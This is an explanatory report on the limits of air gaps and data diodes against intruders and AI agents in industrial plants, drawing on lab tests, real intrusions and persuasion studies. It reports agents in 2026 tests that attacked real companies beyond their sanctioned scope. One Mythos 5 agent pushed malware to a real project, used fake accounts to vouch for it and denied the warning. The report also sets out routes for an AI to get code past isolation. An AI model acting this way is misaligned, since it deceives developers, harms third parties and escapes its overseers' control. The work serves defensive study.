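Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China, has spent years inside the networks of US utilities and other vital services without causing any known physical damage. McLaughlin reports that officials fear it is keeping its access for a conflict, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In 2024 US agencies said the group had stayed in some victims' office networks for at least five years. It usually got in through flaws in internet-facing devices and then used stolen passwords and the computers' own administrative tools, which left little malware to detect.

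The group spent more than 300 days inside the network of one victim, a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Dragos, which helped investigate, reported in 2025 that the intruders had collected information on how the utility ran its plant systems and on the layout of its grid.

An intact barrier around the plant would not protect maps and procedures kept on office computers, and removing intruders from those computers later doesn't recover what they have copied. An owner who finds such an intruder should therefore assume that someone else knows the plant well, and should change what can be changed, starting with passwords and remote access.

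### Leaking data by sound, light, heat or radio

Researchers have shown that an isolated computer can leak data without a network or a USB stick. Software on the computer varies something the machine emits, such as fan noise, the flicker of an indicator light, heat or faint radio waves, and a nearby device picks up the pattern. Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has demonstrated many of these covert channels.

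These covert channels all need malware on the isolated computer first, and that malware has to get in some other way. They also need a receiver close by, such as an infected phone or a camera with a view of the light signal. Most are slow. At 10 bits a second, a 16-character password takes about 13 seconds to send, but a one-megabyte engineering drawing takes more than nine days.

A saboteur can use a covert channel with less capacity than a spy needs. An intruder could learn whether a pump has stopped from a single bit, and the pressure in a vessel from a few more. Such a channel might therefore restore some of the feedback that an air gap removes, if the receiver could stay in place throughout the attack.

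ESET's 2021 survey mentions alleged sightings of methods that exploit radio leaks, but confirms no use in the field. GoldenJackal's tools, which ESET described three years later, also relied on USB sticks. Intruders seem to have had little reason to try anything more exotic while staff kept carrying sticks across the gap. ESET sensibly advises owners to deal with the methods intruders actually use before spending money on shielding against radio leaks.

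### What the public record misses

The known cases don't show how often air gaps fail, because an attack that an air gap stops rarely leads to an incident report. Suppose intruders try to get into 100 isolated plants and succeed at two. The public may hear about the two successes but probably not the 98 failures, many of which the plants' own staff won't have noticed. Anyone who judged by the reports alone would think that air gaps usually fail.

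Undetected crossings distort the record in the other direction. Security companies find much new malware through automatic reports from their products, which an isolated computer can't send. Three of the 17 toolkits in ESET's survey are known only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents. The documents describe them as operating between 2013 and 2016, but ESET has never found a sample. There is no way to tell how many similar toolkits never leaked.

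ESET counts malware only if it has a hidden way to pass data between an isolated system and the attacker, which also skews its survey towards spying. The survey would leave out a program that enters on a USB stick, carries all its instructions and damages a machine without reporting back. Such a program could also go unnoticed, as Stuxnet did, because staff who find a pump worn out early may replace it without looking for malware. The claim that nearly all gap-crossing malware is for spying is therefore less certain than the survey suggests.

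The attacks on exposed equipment are easier to see, because a town can't overlook a locked controller or a dry tap. Even so, CISA took about a month to publish a national count for July. These attacks are also more common, partly because more plants are exposed than isolated. Comparing 17 toolkits with 100 attacked water systems gives only weak evidence of how strong an air gap is, since one toolkit may have had many victims and no one knows how many isolated plants there are.

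The steps each group of intruders had to take are better evidence than the number of cases. In July, intruders who found a controller online could take it over with a default password or none at all. GoldenJackal needed custom malware, a foothold on an online PC and an employee who kept moving USB sticks between machines. That difference would remain even if many more crossings were discovered, but it doesn't establish the minimum effort a crossing requires, because simpler ones may have gone undetected.

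Owners of isolated plants could make the record of intrusions more complete by sending their security logs out through a data diode, since outside analysts might notice infections that plant staff would miss for years.

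## What AI agents have done against industrial control systems

AI agents have taken control of industrial equipment in laboratories, but there is much less evidence of what they have done at real plants. In the best-documented case, an AI model helped an intruder reach a login page between a water utility's office and plant systems, but the intruder did not get past it. Nobody has publicly attributed the July attacks on US water systems or the shutdown of the British generator to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*.

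### A test factory in Virginia

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, published the most realistic laboratory test on 6 October 2026. Its testbed in Chantilly, Virginia, imitated a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of office and plant devices, real PLCs, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Firewalls divided the network into office, buffer and production zones, as in a working factory.

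InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), citing The Register, reports that Booz Allen used two AI models from leading developers and declined to name them. The firm's staff gave the models the boundaries of the network and some general directions, but no engineering documents or guidance on operational technology (OT). The models needed a person's approval before exploiting any flaw or doing anything with a physical effect.

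The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set. According to Help Net Security, one run took just over 16 minutes from the break-in at the network's edge to the first action among the controllers. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights over it and moved it within minutes.

The test of the SCADA platform shows how much feedback helped the models. One model tried to take over the operators' display but edited the wrong version, so nothing changed on the screens. It then identified the version the control room was using, tried again and succeeded. Without a return channel, it would have had no way to detect that its first attempt had failed.

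The model also found that one SCADA gateway had open, logged-in connections to 14 plant devices, including every PLC it had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could therefore command all 14 without breaking into each one. The model noted that it could send commands to the controllers while also making "the operator screens lie". Booz Allen's model only described this kind of attack, which Stuxnet carried out at Natanz. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that nobody showed false process readings deceiving an operator.

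In another test, a model found a protective relay, a device that trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault. The relay repeatedly sent network requests to a partner device that never answered. The model flagged the relay as critical to safety and worked out how an intruder could pose as the missing partner. This method would not work on an electromechanical relay that acts only through its own wired contacts, because it has no network partner to imitate.

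Firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual computers slowed the models or blocked particular actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another method or route. Whether a local setting would stop a persistent agent depends on whether it is wired into the motor's circuit or stored in software.

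Booz Allen chose the objectives and the plant, and it sells the kind of protection that its results make more attractive. Its page *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the Chantilly laboratory alongside its monitoring services. Nobody else can repeat the test exactly without knowing which models it used. The score of eight out of eight counts completed objectives, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

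The human approvals could have biased the results in either direction. Waiting for approval takes time, so an unsupervised agent might finish in less than 16 minutes. But the person could have stopped a clumsy action that would have crashed a controller or alerted the staff of a real plant.

The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, which a skilled engineer could have done too. Changing those passwords and removing unneeded connections would therefore have made the models' task harder. Help Net Security concludes that the main change was speed, since one run combined work that used to take several specialists days, and the evidence fits that conclusion.

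### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the attack on AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps, compared with 32 for The Last Ones, its simulated office network.

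In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, but it failed on the Cooling Tower range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that this failure is not evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial plants, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had not announced a newer rate by late October.

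Ten attempts don't pin down the success rate very well. Three successes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. Even a rate of 30 percent would be useful to an attacker who could keep trying. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7^*n*

after *n* attempts, which is about 66 percent after three and 83 percent after five. On a guarded network, though, each failed attempt gives the staff a chance to notice the intruder and shut the route.

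Cooling Tower had no such guards. AISI describes its two ranges as small and undefended, and the model starts with network access and is not penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Performance was still improving at that limit, which a well-funded attacker could exceed.

AISI has since tested models on a much better defended network, though it had no industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords for its Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research computers.

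| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These OpenAI models matter for plants because attackers often reach the controllers through office computers, which were the part of Cooling Tower that had stopped Mythos Preview. An agent that can get through a hardened office network will reach the plant's boundary more often.

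The network still lacked many of the defences a careful company would have. Its computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, the training and filters that make them refuse to help with attacks. Peter Haigh of the NCSC called the result a significant step up, but said it didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

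One of the barriers in Zero Energy failed because a router was misconfigured. The error let a model forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected servers without first taking over the machines at the edge. The NCSC had helped review the network's security architecture. If specialists can overlook such an error in a small test network, the owner of an old plant has probably overlooked a few. A data diode would not depend on the router's settings, but it would also have blocked the two-way traffic that an office network needs.

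### Adapting an attack to a second controller

In September 2026, the security vendor Forescout ran a narrower test. Its researchers already had code that exploited a known flaw in one WAGO PLC, and they tested whether an AI model could adapt it to a different type of WAGO PLC. This would let them run their own code on that second controller without a password.

The model was Claude, working through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Forescout gave it the existing files, software for analysing the controller's firmware and a live PLC to test on. According to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, the work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model usage fees.

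A researcher helped throughout. In one session Claude misunderstood how the vulnerable part of the firmware worked and wrote code that failed. It also wasted a lot of time on wrong theories and unrelated parts of the program. The researchers switched to a version with a larger context window, told it to ask for help when unsure, and showed it where the flaw was. Once the exploit worked, Claude took minutes to write several programs to run on the controller.

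TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that when the researchers tried to take the attack further, they left the PLC on their test bench permanently unusable. In a plant, the same failure could have stopped a pump and brought a technician to investigate, which would suit an intruder who wanted a shutdown but not one who wanted to stay hidden. Owners who let an AI agent diagnose faults on live controllers also risk this kind of accidental damage.

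Forescout concluded that the difficulty, cost and expertise involved would probably make such attacks less attractive than easier ones. This reasoning makes sense for criminals, who can instead look for a controller with a default password. TechRadar adds that a few hundred dollars would be trivial for a state.

The need for a live controller to test code on is a more lasting limit. Claude found its errors by running code on the target and seeing what happened. An attacker facing an air-gapped plant would have to buy the same model of controller, with the same firmware, and perhaps wreck several before the code was ready. That is far easier than building the test plant that Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers needed, but the attacker would still have to find out which controller and firmware the plant uses.

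### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder stole data from several Mexican government organisations with extensive help from commercial AI. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit recovered the intruder's files. Dragos examined more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that AI models had written, and published the results in *AI in the Breach*.

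Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work. It planned the steps and wrote, tested and fixed the tools. Its main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all built on publicly available techniques. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish.

The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, a platform that passes data between the plant and the office and lets users monitor and control the plant through a web page. Nobody had told Claude to look for plant equipment, but it recognised what the gateway was for, rated it a valuable target and pointed out that a single password protected the login page.

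It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no further sign that the intruder had reached the plant's systems.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that the intruder was looking for data to steal until Claude identified the gateway, and then told Claude to attack. Claude's discovery therefore changed the direction of the intrusion, but a person chose to go on with the attack. A thief who would once have searched an office network only for customer records may now also find the plant through it, because the thief no longer has to know what a gateway looks like.

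Dragos says the model identified the plant-related equipment within hours, a task that usually takes a person much longer. It also says that current models offer no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. Dragos sells monitoring for plant networks, so it has an interest in recommending that owners install more of it. It has less to gain from playing down what AI can do, which makes its finding about the lack of new capabilities more credible.

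The password was a weak defence because anyone who guessed it could have logged in. If the utility had only needed to read the plant's data from the office, a data diode sending that data out to a replica on the office side would have left Claude with no login page to attack.

### Is process knowledge still the main obstacle?

Many people in industrial security think it is easier to get into a plant than to know how to damage it. Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and called many of the attempts on control systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security concludes from the review that attackers tend to lack process knowledge, and compares two attacks on Israeli targets.

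At a food producer, an intruder forced open valves in the refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Any intruder with access could have sent those commands, but predicting their effect required an understanding of refrigeration.

The other attack used ZionSiphon, malware intended to sabotage water treatment and desalination plants. Only the code that spread it by USB stick worked properly. An error in its check for the right target made it delete itself, and the function meant to raise chlorine levels only added text to a file.

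ZionSiphon supports the claim less well than the refrigeration case does. Its makers knew that too much chlorine is dangerous, but they failed to finish the functions needed to make a controller add it. AI models are good at programming, so a group with the same intentions and a capable coding agent might have finished them.

The claim also depends on what the attacker wants. Whoever locked the controllers of more than 30 Minnesota water systems needed hardly any process knowledge to stop pumps, but would have needed more to break them.

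"Process knowledge" covers two of the five things an intruder needs: general knowledge of how to do harm with a plant's equipment, and information about the particular plant. AI models already have much of the general knowledge, but they must find the information about the particular plant or be given it.

In October 2026, the security company Frenos tested the general knowledge of ten models by giving them information about simulated water and power systems and asking for attack plans. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced viable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did so in 36.2 percent.

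Success rates are much lower by a stricter measure. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, drawing on Axios, reports that the three leading models achieved "full success" in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of cases. Frenos found that models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. An agent with a live connection might notice a missing step and correct it, as Booz Allen's did with the display. The attack would probably fail if the same step were missing from a program carried into an isolated plant on a USB stick.

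Frenos did not name the models or let them act on real equipment, and it sells security to the operators its findings might alarm. The tests and the Monterrey case also differ in how much of the work people did for the AI:

| Case | Way in | Information about the plant | Knowledge of how to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen | Testers gave a network connection; models breached the perimeter | Models found nearly all of it | Models supplied it, for simple actions |
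| Cooling Tower | Testers gave initial access | Model explored a simulated network | Model supplied it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Forescout | Testers gave a live controller | No plant involved | Model and researcher worked together, on the controller only |
| Frenos | Tests assumed it | Testers supplied it | Models supplied it, often with gaps |
| Monterrey | Intruder and Claude got into the office; the gateway's password held | Claude found the gateway but saw nothing behind it | Never put to use |

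These results considerably weaken the claim as it applies to general engineering knowledge. Booz Allen's models operated equipment from several manufacturers without any guidance on OT, and Frenos's models could usually outline an attack once they had the facts. The results weaken the claim less for serious physical damage, because finding the one combination of valves that destroys a compressor takes more understanding than moving a robotic arm, and nobody has publicly shown an AI agent working out such a combination for an unfamiliar plant and carrying it out.

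Claude recognised a gateway in Monterrey, but recognising a gateway isn't enough to know which pump to stop or what would happen next. Help Net Security therefore overstates Claude's contribution when it says the model supplied "exactly the ingredient" that had been limiting these attacks. The obstacle in that case was access. If engineering knowledge keeps getting easier to get, more intrusions will end the same way, with an attacker who knows roughly what to do but can't get in. Barriers that limit access would then be more useful to owners than they were when most intruders lacked the skill to exploit it.

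Owners can also give away information about their own plants. Kaspersky's researchers think that industrial firms are asking public AI models about their OT problems, and that someone will eventually use the accumulated knowledge against those firms. This is a guess about the future, since developers' policies determine whether models are trained on customers' questions. But an engineer who pastes a control program into a public chatbot has already sent it outside the plant, however good the air gap is.

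### Test environments that were not closed

AI developers and government testers measure a model's hacking skills in environments meant to keep it away from other people's computers. In 2026, agents being tested by three organisations attacked real targets outside these environments.

During testing in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that a later analysis of the attack pointed to a lack of visibility into AI agents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three companies during evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured.

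On 28 July AISI detected a similar problem in its own tests. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times, on two ranges and with seven models. Constellation Research reports that an agent took unsanctioned action on its own in ten of those runs (8 percent). One agent submitted a malicious change to a public software project, then invented online identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the change, and DataCentreNews UK reports that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

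Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* explains that AISI deliberately allows internet access in such tests and disables some safety filters to learn what the models can do. The agents therefore did not break out of anything. Mistakes in the set-up may have made the challenge harder in some runs, but AISI didn't think they fully explained the agents' behaviour. The agents used their connection for something other than its intended purpose, as an intruder does when misusing a supplier's remote access to a plant.

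All three organisations relied on logical isolation, meaning software, settings and instructions on machines that still had some connection to the outside. None of the agents crossed a physical gap, so these incidents provide little evidence about how an air gap would perform. They are strong evidence against relying on settings alone, because the organisations knew they were testing hacking agents and had good reason to contain them. A plant owner who separates the office network from the controllers with a VLAN relies on the same kind of barrier, usually with less expert staff.

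A sandbox, the closed software environment in which testers run an agent, can also leak information about the outside world to the agent. In a test that AISI published in April, an open-source agent called OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken some precautions against this. Such details could help an agent write a convincing message to staff or guess what is on the other side of a barrier.

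Physical disconnection would be awkward for many of these tests. The strongest commercial models run in their developers' data centres, so an outside tester usually needs a network link to use them. The tester can restrict that link to the model's own traffic, but the restriction is also a setting. Testers could instead run an open-weight model on computers in a disconnected room, which would contain the test far better. The test would be slightly out of date, because recent open-weight models are, according to AISI, about as good at hacking as the leading closed models were four to seven months earlier.

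### No known crossing of an air gap or diode

Nobody has publicly reported an AI agent crossing an air gap or sending a command backwards through a data diode. This is weak evidence that agents can't do so, because none of the tests described here included either barrier, and the barrier in the real intrusion in Monterrey was a password. An AI-written program that someone carried into an isolated plant might also go unnoticed for years, as Stuxnet did.

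A laboratory could learn more by testing these barriers directly. It could place an agent on the office side of an outward diode, give it access to the replica of the plant's data and ask it to stop a pump. The agent could not send the command through the diode, so the test would show whether it found another route, such as a forgotten modem or a management port shared by the servers on either side. To test an air gap, the laboratory could have an agent write a control program using only the plant's documents. Staff would check the program as they would any other before the laboratory loaded it from a USB stick, and the agent would get only one try.

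## Could isolation keep an AI from gaining physical control?

There are no public tests of AI agents against air gaps and data diodes, so the case for relying on these barriers rests mainly on reasoning. That reasoning is strong when an AI attacks over a network. It is weaker when the AI can get people or suppliers to carry its code into the plant, and it fails when the owner installs the AI there.

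### The argument for disconnection

In its simplest form, the argument has four steps:

1. To control a physical process, an AI has to change the state of some equipment, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor.
2. That equipment responds only to its controller or to someone's hand, so an AI elsewhere needs a path to the controller.
3. Skill helps an intruder find and use a path, but it is no help where no path exists.
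4. An AI therefore can't control an isolated plant, however capable it becomes.

This argument is appealing because it assumes no limit on the attacker's skill. A password works until someone guesses it, and a firewall until someone finds a flaw in it, so both get weaker as AI improves, but a missing cable does not. The software vendor VIDIZMO writes that an air gap "leaves nothing for a rule to be written against". Vallas, who works for the security company Goldilock Secure, argues that software can always attack other software, so owners need a hardware barrier.

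Some proponents would isolate far more than power stations. Sloan (2026), in *The Galactica option*, suggests disconnecting home refrigerators as well as electricity substations. He says that an air gap improves security about a thousandfold, but gives no calculation for that number.

### Vaughan's two rules

Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who uses AI agents in his own company, turned the argument into a policy. *Firma řízená agenty*, an October 2026 article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, reports the conference speech where he presented it. "I'm not afraid of AI," he said. "I'm afraid of what it can reach." He regards making AI trustworthy as a research problem with no deadline, and limiting its reach as an engineering problem that people already know how to solve.

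He thinks firewalls and separate office networks used to work because attackers were short of time. A skilled person might need weeks to find the one misconfigured machine that offered a way in, and AI has removed that delay. He cites a nearly autonomous attack in Taiwan in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents hit the government's email system, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Computertrends reports no effect on any plant's equipment, so the attack is better evidence for his point about speed than for a claim about physical control.

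Vaughan would disconnect only systems whose takeover could endanger many lives at once. He lists the control of power grids, water and sewage treatment, settlement of national payments, air traffic control, emergency dispatch, and the command of weapons. These systems would follow two rules.

**Nothing enters from outside.** Critical systems run on their own networks over dedicated lines, and any data leaving them goes out through a data diode. Sites that must communicate use private lines, with no public internet backup. Vaughan dismisses the cost because energy companies own so much spare optical fibre that they rent it out. That is a fair answer for a transmission company, but a small town's waterworks has no spare fibre and may depend on a cellular modem.

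**No AI may run behind the air gap.** An air gap does not protect against a system the owner installs behind it. Vaughan notes that companies market AI agents for "fully disconnected" use in critical infrastructure. Under his rule, an AI may read a plant's data through a one-way link but may not act as a controller, an operator, or an agent with access to valves.

He also answers the objection that critical systems are already isolated. He notes that the power grid has security standards, yet Minnesota's waterworks were reachable through cellular modems in July. Those standards apply to electricity companies, so the example shows a gap in the rules more than a failure to follow them. His stronger example is a CISA report on election systems, which found that the "air gap" was often only an assumption and that testers took full control of networks within hours or days. The ISA Global Cybersecurity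 Alliance's *The air gap myth and reality* also reports that assessments typically find unauthorised connections in air-gapped plants, often because engineers who were refused remote access set up a mobile hotspot to get their work done.

### What counts as a path

The argument for disconnection is valid only if "path" means the same thing in every step. If it means a network link, an AI doesn't need a path to affect the controller, because a technician can bring in a program on a USB stick. If it means any way for an AI's output to affect the controller, the AI does need a path, but almost every working plant has one, because staff read email, suppliers send updates and engineers load new programs.

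Skill also matters more than the third step implies. Even a highly skilled AI cannot send light backwards through a data diode, but a persuasive one might create a new path by getting a contractor to connect a modem.

Vaughan makes a more modest claim when he answers the objection about Stuxnet. He concedes that isolation won't stop an intelligence service with someone inside the plant, but he says it turns an attack that a machine could stumble into by itself back into one that needs a person, a plan and physical presence. This claim is much easier to defend. The agents that attacked real companies during tests in 2026 were mostly pursuing some other goal and used whatever connection they found, so an air gap would have made a plant a very unlikely accidental victim. POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, an article by Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, calls those incidents near-misses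 for infrastructure operators.

An AI that was deliberately trying to reach a plant could look for the person it needed.

### People who can be persuaded, deceived or paid

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 percentage points further than a neutral conversation did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

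In another experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A plant could remove the AI's advantage in volume by accepting requests for changes only on a short standard form, but the AI could still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

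When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would hinder an AI that needed an insider's help for a year, for instance to keep carrying USB sticks back and forth, but it would offer little protection if the insider had to plug in a stick only once.

An AI may not need to know much about a person to persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on personal tailoring. In one study, messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but another study found only small effects.

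None of this shows that an AI could talk an engineer into sabotage. Giving a few pence to charity is legal and costs almost nothing, while loading an unapproved program could get the engineer fired or imprisoned. Deception requires much less of the engineer, who only has to believe that the program is approved.

The Anthropic Claude Mythos 5 agent that pressed a public software project to accept malicious code during AISI's July tests tried that kind of deception. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent noticed that a real developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records, and wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's projects would get it into its target.

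The agent's change looked like an ordinary bug fix. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student, spotted the malware and warned the project's maintainer. The agent denied it, writing in one reply, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The agent also used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and found it useful. It sent the developers emails with malicious downloads, and it signed one report in Danish to win over a Danish-speaking maintainer, according to Thubron in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*.

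Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He resolved the doubt by running the code in a sealed environment and asking Claude to help evaluate it. The maintainer then refused the change. A security executive quoted in SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* credited a vigilant AISI researcher with stopping the attempt, but in the later report Demir and the maintainer play a larger part. AISI ended the tests within about an hour of an alert about unusual network traffic.

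The case shows that relying on a second opinion can be risky. A plant that requires two people to approve a program gains little if the second approval comes from an account the AI created, or from a colleague who only reads the first person's message. Demir's check worked because he tested the code himself. A plant engineer could do the equivalent by running the new program on a spare controller and confirming the request with a colleague face to face.

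AISI cautions that its test design partly enabled the behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent considered whether GitHub was real and decided that it probably was, but still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI found across all the runs, 17 were by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is evidence that an agent can choose to deceive people without being told to, but not that the deception would work on trained plant staff.

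Payment might be simpler than either persuasion or deception. An AI with access to money could hire a contractor to fit a "monitoring box" in a roadside cabinet, and the contractor might have no reason to suspect anything. Hiring a courier would not be new, since accounts of Stuxnet suggest that someone carried it into Natanz for an intelligence service. A plant can reduce this risk by letting visitors work only on jobs that its own staff ordered, and by checking the cabinet afterwards.

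### Code and designs from suppliers

The operators of an isolated plant have to trust the companies that supply its software, and those companies build on code from many others. If the maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's change, the malware could have reached anyone who later installed the project. Software containing it might eventually have arrived at an isolated plant on a USB stick, as a legitimate update. The vendor's digital signature would not have revealed the malware, because the vendor would have signed the code without knowing it was there.

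An AI doesn't have to break into a supplier if the supplier's engineers ask it to write the code. Siemens, for example, sells an AI assistant that drafts controller programs inside its engineering software. A model could write a harmful program by mistake or, if it had goals of its own, on purpose. An air gap wouldn't stop the program in either case, because it would be brought in as an approved file.

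Testing alone can't rule out a hidden fault. A program with 20 on/off inputs has 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations, and an engineer who tried one every second would need 12 days. With 40 inputs, the same test would take about 35,000 years, not counting timers and stored values. Testing could easily miss a fault that appeared only when both pumps had run for six hours during a storm. Keeping control programs short enough for an engineer to read in full is good practice, and it also improves security.

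Even a device that no network can reach may depend on an AI's work. If an engineer asks an AI to size a relief valve and the AI recommends one that is too small, the valve won't protect the pressure vessel, even though nobody can hack it. An independent calculation would catch this error more cheaply than any network defence.

Isolated plants may soon have more software updates to inspect. Simonovich expects AI to uncover so many flaws that vendors will release patches faster and stop supporting many older versions. An isolated plant would then have to bring in more files or run more software with known flaws. If it brings in more files without adding inspection hours, staff will have less time to check each one.

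Code that arrives in an update gets no instructions from outside, so, as with Stuxnet, the attacker can't correct it once it is inside. This limit doesn't apply if the supplier also has remote access to the plant.

### AI that the owner installs

Many owners already use AI in or around their plants. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* lists dashboards that supplement SCADA, real-time management of electrical load and, more recently, groups of AI agents that help operators make decisions. Vaughan describes GE Vernova's GridOS Data Fabric, which runs on Microsoft's cloud and connects grid control systems with business IT so that companies can apply AI to control-room data.

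In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). According to the guidance, small predictive models usually run near the equipment, and some modern PLCs use one to spot abnormal readings or balance loads. Large language models usually run in the business systems at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

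The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can invent plausible but false information. They also advise owners to:

- push data out of the plant to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the plant's network;
- limit active control by AI without a person in the loop;
- make sure each process can fall back to conventional automation or manual control;
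- log what the AI does under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff and other machines.

Vaughan supports his second rule by citing the guidance's advice on exporting data, but the guidance is voluntary and more permissive than he is. It allows predictive models inside the plant and discusses cases where an AI updates control logic, as long as safety limits or independent sensors bring a person in when something looks wrong.

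The difference matters less for predictive models than for agents. A small model that estimates whether a bearing is overheating can be wrong, but it can't form a plan or look for another route when someone blocks it. A language-model agent with permission to write set points can at least try to do both. If owners can't accept a complete ban, a narrower rule that keeps agents out and stops any model from writing to controllers would address most of the danger.

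Many useful applications would survive either rule. The agencies give a fictional example of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, intended to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The AI only needs to read data, and a month is enough time to order parts, so the owner could run it behind an outward diode. Balancing a grid's load within seconds is harder to do under the rule, because no operator could enter the changes fast enough. Vaughan responds to complaints about lost innovation by saying that critical systems are not the place for it, but a grid operator that relies on such a tool would be worse off without it.

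AI can also come built into equipment that a plant buys. The agencies warn that some OT devices now include AI and may need an internet connection to work, and they expect more devices with AI that can modify control. A plant could therefore break both of Vaughan's rules by replacing a controller with such a device. The agencies tell buyers to ask whether a product works without the vendor's cloud, and to keep the ability to disable its AI features.

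According to the guidance, staff who rely heavily on AI may over time lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Few practitioners in the SANS survey were confident they could do this safely for long. If that confidence falls further, it will be harder to decide to switch off a misbehaving AI, because operators will be less sure they can run the plant without it.

Even an AI kept outside the isolated system has some influence over the process if an operator types in its advice every day.

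### One plant, many plants or lasting control

An AI, or a person using one, might want to damage any one plant, damage many at once, or run infrastructure for its own purposes for months or years. Isolation protects against some of these aims much better than others.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there are 100 isolated plants, and that harmful code has a 2 percent chance of getting into each one in a given year. If the plants are independent of each other, the chance that at least one falls is

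1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

or about 87 percent. A barrier that works 98 percent of the time at each plant will therefore probably fail somewhere within the year. To get the figure below 10 percent, the owners would have to cut the chance at each plant from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

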